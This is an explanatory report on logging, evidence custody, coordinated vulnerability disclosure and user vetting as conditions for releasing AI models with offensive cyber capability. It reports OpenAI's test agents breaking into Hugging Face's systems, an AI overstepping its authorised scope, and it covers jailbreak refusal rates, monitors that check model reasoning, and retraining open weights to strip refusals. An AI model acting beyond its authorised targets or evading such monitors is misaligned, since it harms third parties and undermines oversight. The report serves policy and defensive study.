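# Logging, evidence custody and vulnerability disclosure as conditions for releasing dual-use AI capabilities

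## Dual-use capabilities, vulnerability disclosure and chain of custody

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI model that serves both protection and attack. The clearest case is finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that someone can use to break security. A model that finds a flaw in a program's code can help the owner repair it or an intruder exploit it. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) reported that the company's systems had already found zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that have no fix yet) in other people's software. AI developers can make the release of such a capability conditional on logging what users do, preserving the logs so that they can serve as evidence, and reporting flaws to whoever can repair them. Most of the practices behind these conditions are older than the models. Security researchers have argued for decades about whom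 to tell about a flaw, and forensic examiners long ago worked out how to preserve computer files for use in court.

Defensive and offensive uses of a vulnerability are hard to separate because both rely on the same information. For example, a small open-source add-on for online shops might let customers track each order on a page whose web address ends in the order number. If the add-on never checks whether the visitor owns the order, a customer with order 10457 can type 10458 and see a stranger's name, address and purchases. The shopkeeper needs to know this to have the check added, but any description of the flaw that helps the shopkeeper would also help a thief who collects home addresses.

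Security tools are also dual-use. Schneier (2001), a cryptographer, recalled the abuse Dan Farmer took for writing SATAN, a program that scans networks for weaknesses. A few years later, such scanners were ordinary products for administrators. L0phtCrack began as a hacker's tool for breaking passwords and was later sold, as LC 3.0, as a way to test for weak ones. Schneier still objected to handing out easy-to-use exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. He argued that an exploit separates skill from ability, since anyone can run it once it exists. A model that writes exploits on request has much the same effect even if nobody distributes the exploits, so releasing the ability to exploit flaws is a more serious step than releasing the ability to find them.

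### Three kinds of record

Suppose a security tester asks a model to examine the parcel add-on. The developer's log of that session is a record of **use**. It shows which account made the request, what code the account submitted, what the model answered and which commands the model ran. The developer needs this record to tell a tester from a thief, because their individual requests may look identical while their behaviour over a week may differ. The tester may also need it to prove that the work stayed within the scope of the job, and an investigator will want it if something goes wrong.

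If the model finds the missing check, this creates a record of the vulnerability that lists the affected version, the steps to reproduce the problem, and who has heard about it and when. The add-on's maintainers need the whole record to write a fix, but the shops only need to know that a fix exists and how urgently to install it.

An **incident** record begins when someone copies ten thousand customer addresses, or when the model, told to test one shop, continues into another shop's systems. The people who need it are the customers whose addresses were copied, the shops, the authorities, and the developer, who has to stop it from happening again.

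Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common system for reporting AI flaws. They define a vulnerability as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. Existing channels often accept reports of only one of these. Among the 12 reporting systems they surveyed, the form from CERT/CC, an American coordinating body, accepts vulnerabilities, while the form from CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, accepts security incidents. The person who finds the parcel flaw and also sees signs that someone has used it may have to fill in two forms.

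Each kind of record also needs a different level of secrecy. A vulnerability record should stay private until there is a fix and then become public. An incident record has to reach victims quickly. A log of use can hold a customer's private code and has no natural publication date. But the records overlap, because the log of the tester's session contains full details of the unfixed flaw, and anyone who steals the log also gets the vulnerability.

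### From bug secrecy to coordinated disclosure

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw told only the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software). In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that spread from machine to machine, showed how exposed the internet was. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded by funding a group called CERT to coordinate the defence, Schneier recalled in a 2000 newsletter excerpted by the University of Fribourg. CERT became the clearing house for vulnerabilities. It verified reports, alerted vendors, and published the details once a fix was available.

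That last condition was the weak point, because a vendor could avoid publication by never writing a fix. Schneier describes flaws that went unfixed for years and vendors that threatened researchers who wanted to go public.

The full disclosure movement grew out of this frustration. Researchers posted flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. In December 1994, a Bugtraq contributor claimed that one vendor had started on its patches only when a group named 8lgm announced that it would publish, and jokingly suggested that CERT graph how long each company took. The claim was anecdotal, and the contributor doubted that anyone needed hard data to believe it. An article published by USENIX (1999), the association of computing systems professionals, defines full disclosure as spreading information about vulnerabilities, and expressly excludes specific exploits and the embarrassment of vendors.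 In practice, disclosure went further, and Schneier thought that vendors dismissed a flaw as theoretical until they saw working demonstration code.

Vendors also had reasons to object to researchers publishing flaws. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and listed five pieces of malicious code, including Code Red and Nimda, that attackers had written after researchers showed how the flaws worked. Some researchers also gave vendors almost no time to respond. ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* reports that Georgi Guninski, a Bulgarian bug hunter, published a flaw in Internet Explorer 5.5 a day after telling Microsoft.

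Schneier's framing of the debate over publishing vulnerabilities is still useful. He plots the danger from a single flaw over time. The danger is low while nobody knows of the flaw, climbs as word spreads, and jumps when somebody writes an exploit. It falls when the vendor issues a patch, but never to zero, because many people don't install patches. Schneier called the area under this curve the window of exposure. Both sides want to shrink it, advocates of secrecy by keeping the danger low and advocates of publication by shortening the time it lasts.

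Whether silence or publication works better depends on what attackers know and how vendors behave. If attackers often know of a flaw before the vendor does, silence protects fewer people than it seems to. If vendors repair flaws promptly without pressure, publication adds danger without any benefit. Schneier agreed that secrecy would be viable if companies behaved that way, but objected that history showed they didn't. He advised giving the vendor a few weeks' notice of publication and then sticking to the date. By then CERT was giving vendors 45 days, and Microsoft was proposing 30.

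Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting a flaw privately first and making it public later, on a schedule. The *CERT Guide to CVD*, published by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC, the original CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, defines it more broadly to include gathering information from finders, coordinating how the parties share it, and disclosing the flaws along with their remedies. The guide goes back to *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017), part of which covers how the process goes wrong.

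Coordinated disclosure fails most easily when many vendors are involved. In October 2001 a research group at Oulu University in Finland found flaws in the handling of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, and at first kept them private. According to Schneier's newsletter Crypto-Gram, the flaws affected hundreds of different devices, from operating systems to digital cameras. A handful of academics can hardly contact that many vendors and hold them all to one disclosure date. Coordinators, neutral bodies that pass reports between finders and vendors, exist for such cases and for simpler ones in which a vendor doesn't reply.

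Two international standards cover the vendor's side of vulnerability disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 explains how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories about flaws and their remedies. ISO/IEC 30111 addresses their internal work, from checking a report to releasing the fix. Neither prescribes how many days a finder should wait before publishing.

### How 90 days became the norm

The number that most people in the field now have in mind comes from Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to hunt for flaws in widely used software. Its researchers had previously let vendors choose the date of publication, and had done so for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, Project Zero (2019) explains in its public answers on the policy, and some never came. (Project Zero uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" for that older arrangement alone. In CERT/CC's wider sense,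 a private report with a deadline is a form of CVD too, and the wider sense is the common one.)

Disclosure deadlines predate Project Zero. Google (2015) called the team's 90-day deadline middle-of-the-road, citing CERT's 45 days, Yahoo's 90 and the 120 of ZDI, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers. Project Zero's strictness was new. Lemos (2015) reported in *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* that in January 2015 the team published a Microsoft flaw before Microsoft had patched it, for the second time, and did the same to Apple within two weeks. Google softened the rule the next month with a 14-day grace period, open only to vendors that name a release date within it. By July 2025 it had granted exceptions in 10 of 2,103 cases. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

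Of the 1,927 issues Project Zero counted between the start of the grace period and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the extra fortnight. The other 60, about 3 percent, became public with no patch available. Roughly one fix in eight needed the grace period. This record looks good, but it is harder to say how much of it the deadline caused. The comparison is with the team's own account of its earlier experience, without a control group, and a report from Google may get attention that a stranger's email does not. The best evidence for a causal effect is that one vendor responded 40 percent faster to bugs in the same target over a seven-year period. The deadline could explain this, but so could a general improvement in the vendor's habits.

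Google adjusted its disclosure policy because deadlines had side effects. Willis (2020), of Project Zero, complained that vendors were "papering over the cracks" with patches that did not fix the root cause, and worried that the push for speed made this worse. From 2020 the team withheld details for the full 90 days even when a fix came early, to give vendors time to repair the flaw properly and users time to install the patch. In 2021 it changed the policy to publish details 30 days after the fix, provided the fix arrived within the 90 days.

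A common objection to publishing an unpatched flaw is that it endangers users. Project Zero responds that it usually discloses one link of the chain an attacker needs, that completing the chain takes substantial work, and that anyone skilled enough to do it could find other flaws anyway. This argument is reasonable for human attackers, but it depends on the remaining work being difficult, and a model that writes exploits makes that work easier. OpenAI's 2025 policy already departs from the norm by leaving disclosure timelines open-ended by default.

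### One flaw, from discovery to CVE record

The CERT Coordination Center's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the process into six phases, adapted from ISO/IEC 30111, and gives each participant a role. The parcel add-on can go through all six phases.

1. **Discovery.** A shop's customer who happens to be a programmer notices that changing the order number opens other people's orders. She is the *finder*. She stops after one stranger's page, sets up a test shop of her own, and confirms the flaw there.
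2. **Reporting.** She is also the *reporter*, as finders often are. She writes to the add-on's two volunteer maintainers, who are the *vendor* in this story, with the version, the steps and the date on which she means to publish. Two weeks pass without an answer, so she turns to a *coordinator*, who finds a working address.
3. **Validation and prioritisation.** The maintainers repeat her steps, see a stranger's test order, and put the repair ahead of their other work.
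4. **Remediation.** They write the missing check, and she confirms that it closes the hole. Meanwhile they request a CVE identifier, the flaw's number in a public catalogue. A *CVE Numbering Authority*, a body with the right to assign these numbers, reserves one. It consists of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2016-7613, and the entry stays empty for now.
5. **Public awareness.** The maintainers release the new version with an advisory, and the authority publishes the CVE record: the product, the affected versions, a description, and a link to the advisory. The finder publishes her own account as well.
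6. **Deployment.** The shops, as *deployers*, install the update.

Two of these steps are less straightforward in practice. Because the add-on is open source, anyone can see the repair as soon as the maintainers post the code. Project Zero considers a public source code patch usually equivalent to disclosure, since attackers study patches to find the flaws they fix. The CVE number should be ready by then. In its 2015 policy, Google emphasized this even for vendors that miss the deadline, so that the first public mention of a flaw includes its identifier.

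A CVE record also doesn't show when a flaw stops being a threat, because it marks publication and a published flaw may remain exploitable for years. Willis (2025) describes a delay further up the supply chain, where one vendor fixes a component and another vendor that builds it into a product takes months to pass the fix on. If a company sells a ready-made web shop that includes the parcel add-on, its customers have to wait for that company's update and may not know they are waiting. Since 2025 Project Zero has therefore announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, that it has done so. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the vendor, product, report date and disclosure deadline without technical detail, which is about the least a useful vulnerability record can contain.

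### Chain of custody

Suppose the update came too late for one shop, and somebody had already stepped through its order numbers and copied every address. The shop's web server logged the visits. If the case goes to court, the suspect's lawyer will ask who could have edited the log in the meantime. The answer comes from the chain of custody, a documented history of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it.

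ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), sets out four basic steps. Identification is searching for potential evidence, recognising it and documenting it. Collection is gathering the physical items that hold it, such as a disk or a phone, and acquisition is copying the data. Preservation is protecting the integrity or original condition of the material from then on. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (SP 800-86), from the US standards institute NIST, adds a custody log, in which investigators record every person who had custody of the evidence, with each action and its time. They lock the evidence away when nobody is using it, examine only a copy, and verify that the original and the copy still match.

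For the shop, the custody log might read like this (the entries are invented):

| When | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:10 | Shop's administrator | Found the server log; copied it to a blank disk; wrote down a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change |
| 3 March, 09:40 | Shop's administrator | Sealed the disk and locked it in the safe |
| 5 March, 14:00 | Administrator and investigator | Administrator handed over the disk; both signed |
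| 5 March, 15:30 | Investigator | Made a working copy; compared hashes, which matched; examined the copy only |

A gap in this table, such as a night when the disk lay on a desk, wouldn't prove that anyone had touched the data, but the defence could use it to challenge the evidence. During such a gap, the evidence could have undergone what ISO/IEC calls spoliation, which is any change, made or allowed, that reduces its value. Tampering is deliberate spoliation. A careless administrator can commit spoliation just by letting the server overwrite its old entries.

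Collecting the evidence is therefore urgent. NIST advises investigators to consider how quickly each source of data will disappear when they decide what to copy first, and gives log files that the system overwrites as one example. If it is unclear whether anyone will need the evidence, the default is to preserve it.

An AI developer's logs fit this scheme with some stretching. ISO/IEC wrote the 2012 standard with disks, phones, cameras and networked computers in mind, and a record of a model session usually has no single disk to seal in a bag. Acquisition therefore matters more than collection, and the transfers to document are mostly grants of access and exports of files. Careful handling also can't protect a log from changes made before the first entry in the chain of custody. If an employee altered the log before the administrator copied it, the chain in the table above would preserve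 the altered version. NIST's remedy is to forward copies of logs to secure central servers as events happen, so that an intruder on the original machine can't reach them.

This preparation, called forensic readiness, is outside the scope of the ISO/IEC standard, whose procedures start after an incident. For a developer it comes first, because investigators can only take custody of logs that someone chose to keep.

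## Choosing a form of release and the records it allows

A developer can log what a model does only while the model runs on the developer's own computers or those of a contracted company. The form of release therefore largely determines what records the developer can keep. The four main options are to keep the model for the developer's own staff, open it to vetted partners, sell access to everybody behind safeguards that refuse dangerous requests, or publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

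| Form of release | What the developer can log | Whom it can identify | Can it withdraw access? | Disclosure duties still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Every prompt, answer and command, plus training and test runs | Its own staff, and the agents they start | Yes, at once | Reporting flaws that its own work turns up; warning authorities about the capability; reporting incidents |
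| Vetted partners | Requests and answers, as far as contracts allow; nothing that partners do later on their own machines | Each partner organisation, and single users if they have separate accounts | Yes, partner by partner | The same, plus a contractual duty on partners to report flaws they find in other people's software |
| General access with safeguards | The same traffic in far larger volume, so software has to read most of it | An account and a means of payment, either of which may be false | Yes, account by account, though a banned user can try to open another | Reporting its own findings and the misuse it detects; it can't check whether users report theirs |
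| Published weights | Downloads at most | The account that downloaded the file, at most | No | Whatever it does before publication, and general warnings afterwards |

Internal use gives the fullest logs, but it can still cause incidents. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in its next model, Astra. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls and put monitors on every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

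For such cases, US agencies now recommend that developers keep more than a transcript and preserve the model's weights and the training or test environment, as far as an investigation needs them. An investigator can then rerun the model in the same environment, which a log alone doesn't allow. The recommendation comes from ten voluntary practices that NIST, CISA and the NSA published in October for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.)

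Vetted and general access can produce equally detailed logs. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default for its Mythos models, which only approved partners can use, and for its generally available Fable models. In *Covered Models*, the company explains that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Vetted access makes the logged activity easier to trace to a responsible party, because each partner is a named organisation with a contract, whereas a general account may have been opened with a stolen credit card.

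A government can also force a developer to withdraw a hosted model. According to a notice on the web page for Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from June 2026. By November, Anthropic listed both as available, though Mythos 5 only to approved partners. Such an order would have little effect on published weights. Even for a hosted model, withdrawal only stops new requests, and users keep any exploits they have already copied.

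### Claude Mythos Preview: defenders first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to offer it to the public. It explained why in *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the programme that would give partners access. Anthropic wrote that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and had already found thousands of severe ones, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company expected such capabilities to spread before long, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely. Since repairs take time, it wanted the owners of important software to have the model first.

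The other forms of release suited this aim poorly. Internal use would have helped only the projects that Anthropic scanned itself. General access required safeguards that could reliably stop an attacker, and Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) that no company, itself included, had them. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before relying on them for one like Mythos Preview.

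Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet security requirements that the announcement did not include. Partners were to use the model for defensive work on their own and open-source software, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

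It did not mention logging. This matters because the permitted work included penetration testing, in which testers simulate attacks that look much like real ones. A third-party summary of the model's technical documentation, also titled *Project Glasswing*, adds that classifiers (programs that scan traffic for signs of misuse) monitored the partners' sessions but did not block them. Blocking attacks would have made the model useless to penetration testers. But without blocking, Anthropic depends on its records to notice a partner's employee who uses the model for crime, and it did not announce how long it would keep those records or who could read them. Partners could also reach the model through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so several companies might hold parts of the record.

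The announcement also left open what happened to flaws that partners found in other people's code. Anthropic published hashes for many of the unpatched flaws it had found itself, so that outsiders could later check that the details it revealed were the ones it had held in April. It announced no comparable rule for the partners, who were free to scan open-source projects they did not maintain.

In *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, commentators granted that Anthropic's caution might be justified but saw in it "elements of a publicity stunt". They recalled that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2, a much weaker text generator, in 2019, citing danger. The comparison is limited because the danger OpenAI described was hard to test, whereas reviewers can check whether a software flaw exists. By 22 May reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had confirmed about nine in ten of the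 suspected severe flaws they checked. Anthropic may still have wanted publicity, even if the danger was real.

It is less clear whether the head start was long enough for people to write and install repairs. By the same date, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 severe open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Most reports were still early in their 90-day window, but some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down.

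Anthropic has since moved from invitations to applications. On 6 October it opened an expanded verification programme with three levels of access, and it is moving Glasswing's members into one of them.

### GPT-6 Astra: one model, two levels of access

OpenAI released one model at two levels of access. It announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), on 1 September, that Astra would soon be available, but that only a small group of "alpha testers" would at first be able to use it for advanced cyber work. A wider group of defenders would get this access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

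OpenAI based the decision on its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to levels of capability. A model is Critical in cyber security if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

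Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into exploits. Astra scored 100 percent, but OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, Google's JavaScript engine. OpenAI found that Astra did far better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, Astra also discovered and used two zero-day vulnerabilities, which OpenAI then began reporting to the maintainers. Developers should therefore have a reporting procedure ready before they test for this capability.

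OpenAI planned for harm from malicious users and from a model that acts beyond its authority. To counter malicious users, it trained Astra to refuse more often and set stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests (attempts to trick a model past its rules), compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. To counter unauthorised actions, OpenAI added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

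The refusal rate shows why records matter even when safeguards are good. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences behind the model's refusals, so this isn't an estimate of actual misuse. But a developer who examines each request separately misses what a record of all ten would show.

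OpenAI described the monitors at some length, but not the records they leave. *Path to Astra* does not state how long the logs are kept, who may read them, or whether the alpha testers are monitored less closely. The log should also record what permissions an account had on the day of a request, because a reviewer may find the same request legitimate from a tester and suspicious from a general user.

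The choice of testers also has a commercial side. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced functions, and that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cyber security as a critical source of revenue. This commercial interest is a reason to record why each organisation was chosen, though it doesn't make the selection wrong.

### What published weights take away

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own machine. No request reaches the developer, so the developer has nothing to log and no records to place in custody. The classifiers on the developer's servers don't screen the downloaded copy, and a downloader with some skill can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Taking the file offline later doesn't remove copies already downloaded. The same problems arise if the weights are stolen. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*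 (O'Brien et al., 2024), a proposal for early warnings about new AI capabilities, lists stolen weights and premature publication among the main routes by which the wrong people could get a capability.

Some evidence survives elsewhere, in the victim's logs and perhaps on a suspect's computer, which may hold the model and its output. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that companies that rent out computing power could keep records and refuse to host a dangerous model, but this wouldn't affect people who run the model on their own hardware.

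Tests without safeguards are the best guide to what a published model could do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, switched off the cyber safeguards of GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra and had the models attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, both models broke in on every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

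Neither Astra model has published weights, so the practical question is how soon an open model will reach this level. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. This forecast is weak evidence about the lag of open models in particular, because it covers competitors in general and comes from a company that sells access to the leading model. The size of the lag may also be a poor measure of risk. An open model that matched Mythos Preview at the end of 2026 would still be well behind Astra, but the flaws that Mythos Preview can find would be just as dangerous if software owners hadn't fixed them.

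Published weights cannot be recalled, so any conditions on open weights have to be set before publication. The developer can use the model, with its safeguards off, to search for flaws in the operating systems, browsers and libraries that most people depend on, and report what it finds. It can then delay publication until vendors have had time to make repairs. Under the convention Anthropic follows, a finder publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. A developer that applied this convention to the model's release would wait up to about 135 days after its last report. It can also warn the authorities and keep its test logs and a hash of the published file. The hash would let an investigator recognise that exact model on a seized disk.

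These conditions reduce the danger without removing it. A scan finds only what one developer's tools and budget allow, and users often get more out of a model later with better tools around it. The delay also leaves many potential users without access. Anthropic had about 200 partners after the June expansion, but the company itself thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such capabilities. The two volunteers behind the parcel add-on are unlikely to be a priority for any developer choosing partners, but they could use an open model without being chosen.

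### Warning the government about a capability

When a model can find thousands of vulnerabilities, no single company can patch them all. O'Brien and colleagues therefore adapted coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) to AI capabilities, after interviewing 66 experts. In their scheme, *finders* (developers, outside testers, independent researchers and government evaluators) report evidence of a dangerous capability to a *coordinator*, preferably a US government office. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to *defenders*, such as the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, other AI companies, or cyber security teams. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public or attackers get a model that has it.

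In their worked example, a developer discovers partway through a training run that its model can attack critical infrastructure, and reports this to the coordinator. CISA verifies the result, the developer tightens security, and the two use the model to find flaws for repair. When an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little. Project Glasswing resembles the repair stage of this example, except that a company takes the role they gave to the government.

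O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to set mandatory reporting deadlines for developers and to protect companies and whistleblowers who report. They noted that companies feared leaks of trade secrets, and that testers might face prosecution for what a model revealed. They estimated that the coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. An executive order by President Biden already required some reports from developers at the time, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

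The closest existing arrangement is voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Another firm, Alston & Bird, points to a clause that bars using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing. The order also provides for a clearinghouse led by the Treasury to validate software flaws and prioritise patches, according to Mondaq. The clearinghouse would coordinate the response to vulnerabilities, which comes after the warning about a capability that O'Brien and colleagues had in mind.

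Outsiders can't judge how well the arrangement works. The White House finished the framework in August but did not plan to publish it, and Fortune (2026) reported that the covered models, the thresholds and the list of trusted partners remained unknown. The Next Web called the framework a de facto gate that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposed using independent research centres as assessors and publishing the criteria for trusted partners. O'Brien and colleagues listed impartiality among the qualities a coordinator needs, but the NSA has some interest in flaws staying unfixed because it breaks into foreign networks for intelligence.

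The government also has limited capacity to test models. The Commerce Department's AI centre, which has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent head in November and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). British testing also depends on developers' goodwill. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that Britain's AISI would not get the two companies' new models, although it has tested both versions of Astra. In October two US senators, Cantwell and Rounds, urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal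 government around AI safety, security*. Until such requirements are in place, a developer that discovers a new capability decides for itself whether to warn the government, and the vendors whose software is at risk may never learn whether it did.

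## Vetting users and the terms they accept

A developer that offers vetted access has to decide whom to admit and what to make them promise. These decisions create records. If someone uses an approved account to attack a web shop, an investigator will want to know who held the account, what purpose they gave, and whether the developer had reason to doubt them. OpenAI and Anthropic both run admission programmes for security work, called Daybreak (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber) and the Cyber Verification Program respectively.

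### From application to suspension

Suppose a firm of four testers examines online shops, including some that run the parcel add-on, and wants a model that won't refuse to write an exploit. It starts with an application form. In August 2026 the Telugu edition of OpenAI's form for Trusted Access for Cyber, with the contract in English, had sections for the organisation's identity, the applicant, any existing relationship with OpenAI, and the planned use. The applicant had to declare that they had authority to sign and that the answers were accurate to the best of their knowledge, after reasonable inquiry. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, only an owner or administrator of the account can apply for an organisation, and nobody can edit the application afterwards. The applicant can download a copy with the terms, so both sides can keep the same record of the firm's claims.

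Both companies then check identity through Persona, a verification firm. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that Persona emails the contact on the form to verify the business, and that OpenAI then makes its own eligibility checks. Anthropic asks an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number, and asks the applicant for government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* identifies Anthropic as the data controller, the party that decides how the personal data are used. In *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who people are.

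The identity check shows which person or registered company applied for an account, but not who is using it a month later. To narrow this gap, OpenAI requires individual users to register a physical security key and turns off password sign-in for their accounts, so a stolen password can't be used to get in. Existing users had until 1 October to comply.

The developer then judges the stated purpose. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use, and how much the applicant could improve wider security. It then confirms which models the organisation may use, which staff may use them, and in which workspace. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for its lowest tier and two weeks for the next, though demand has made the second wait longer. Anthropic (2026) warned one applicant that it would still block ransomware development whatever the applicant's status. The warning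 was in an approval email of 2 September, which the applicant posted online and which included a case reference number.

OpenAI's approval takes effect only after an administrator enables the access for particular staff or for one project, and in many cases the user must also switch it on for the request. When the user does so, the logged request can show that they asked for looser safeguards. Before the model GPT-6.1 Terra, a program that left out the setting got the highest level of access available to it, so a missing setting in older logs doesn't mean that the normal safeguards applied.

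Anthropic limits its second tier to 75 users per organisation and its highest to 25, including administrators. If an organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access to that tier until it is back within the limit. Administrators can add people from the approved team without a new application, so the list of users may change many times after approval. Identifying the person responsible for a particular session therefore requires a dated record of who held each seat, not just the original form.

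Both developers can also suspend or withdraw access, and the reason they record matters. On OpenAI's user forum, a contributor to *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) complained of losing approved access overnight in August. The user saw a message that their identity couldn't be verified or their account was ineligible. One complaint doesn't show how often such failures happen. But if the developer's own record were as vague as the message, an investigator could mistake a software fault for a ban.

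### OpenAI's addendum, clause by clause

Approved organisations accept the Trusted Access for Cyber addendum, six clauses that OpenAI adds to its ordinary service agreement. The addendum makes an organisation's application answers part of the contract. If the testers wrote that they would examine only their own test shops, attacking someone else's shop would break a written promise as well as a general policy.

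In the opening clause, the customer warrants that those answers are "true and correct in all respects", a stricter standard than the signer's declaration, which covers only what the signer knows after reasonable inquiry. The customer must also report changes. One sentence limits this duty to material changes, but the next makes it a material breach not to tell OpenAI in writing if *any* answer is out of date. A careful customer would follow the stricter sentence and report even a new contact person. These notices let the developer reconstruct what it knew about a customer on a given day.

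OpenAI then restricts use to the customer's own staff, for legitimate, defensive and authorised security purposes. A separate clause prohibits "cyber abuse", which includes unauthorised access, credential theft, destructive software, and helping sanctioned entities or known malicious actors. It still allows malware analysis, authorised testing and planning simulated attacks, as long as the work doesn't enable real harm or target live systems without permission. These limits depend on facts outside the conversation with the model, such as whether the target of an exploit agreed to the test.

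The clause on credentials lists the organisation's account number, API keys (codes that identify its software to OpenAI) and user accounts that OpenAI has approved. The customer may give access only to staff who need it, and may not share the credentials or sell access to the model's capabilities without written consent. The customer is responsible for everything done with the credentials. It must notify OpenAI immediately if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone has used them without authority, or that anyone has used the model for an unapproved purpose. This duty covers the customer's own employees, so a manager who discovers that a tester has misused the model must report the tester. OpenAI does not specify how many hours "immediately" allows, and the duty offers little protection if the customer itself is the criminal.

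OpenAI reserves the right to take any action it considers necessary, including suspension without a refund, demands for more documents, and new conditions on use. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to give reasons, offer an appeal, or preserve evidence before closing an account. A right to suspend without warning is defensible because speed matters when an attack is under way, but a duty to record the reason wouldn't slow a suspension down.

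Under the last clause, the customer indemnifies OpenAI, covering its costs if a third party claims damages because someone used the approved credentials in breach of the addendum. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. Because the customer is also responsible for all activity under its credentials, it might have to pay for what a thief did with a stolen key. This gives a bank a stronger reason to guard its keys than it gives a four-person testing firm with few assets to lose. Government bodies that cannot legally accept the indemnity are exempt.

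OpenAI sets extra terms for governments. Their users may do only lawful defensive work that supports an approved government mission, environment or piece of protected infrastructure. OpenAI still forbids offensive operations, unauthorised access and sabotage. Contractors may use the access only to support the approved government work, not for their own products or general company security.

By late November the form had become OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*. To join, applicants still had to submit a complete, accurate application and be willing to answer further questions. OpenAI's help pages for Daybreak keep the addendum's main limits, including its rules on authorised use, resale and cyber abuse. They don't mention the indemnity or the duty to report changed answers, so they don't show whether OpenAI has altered those clauses.

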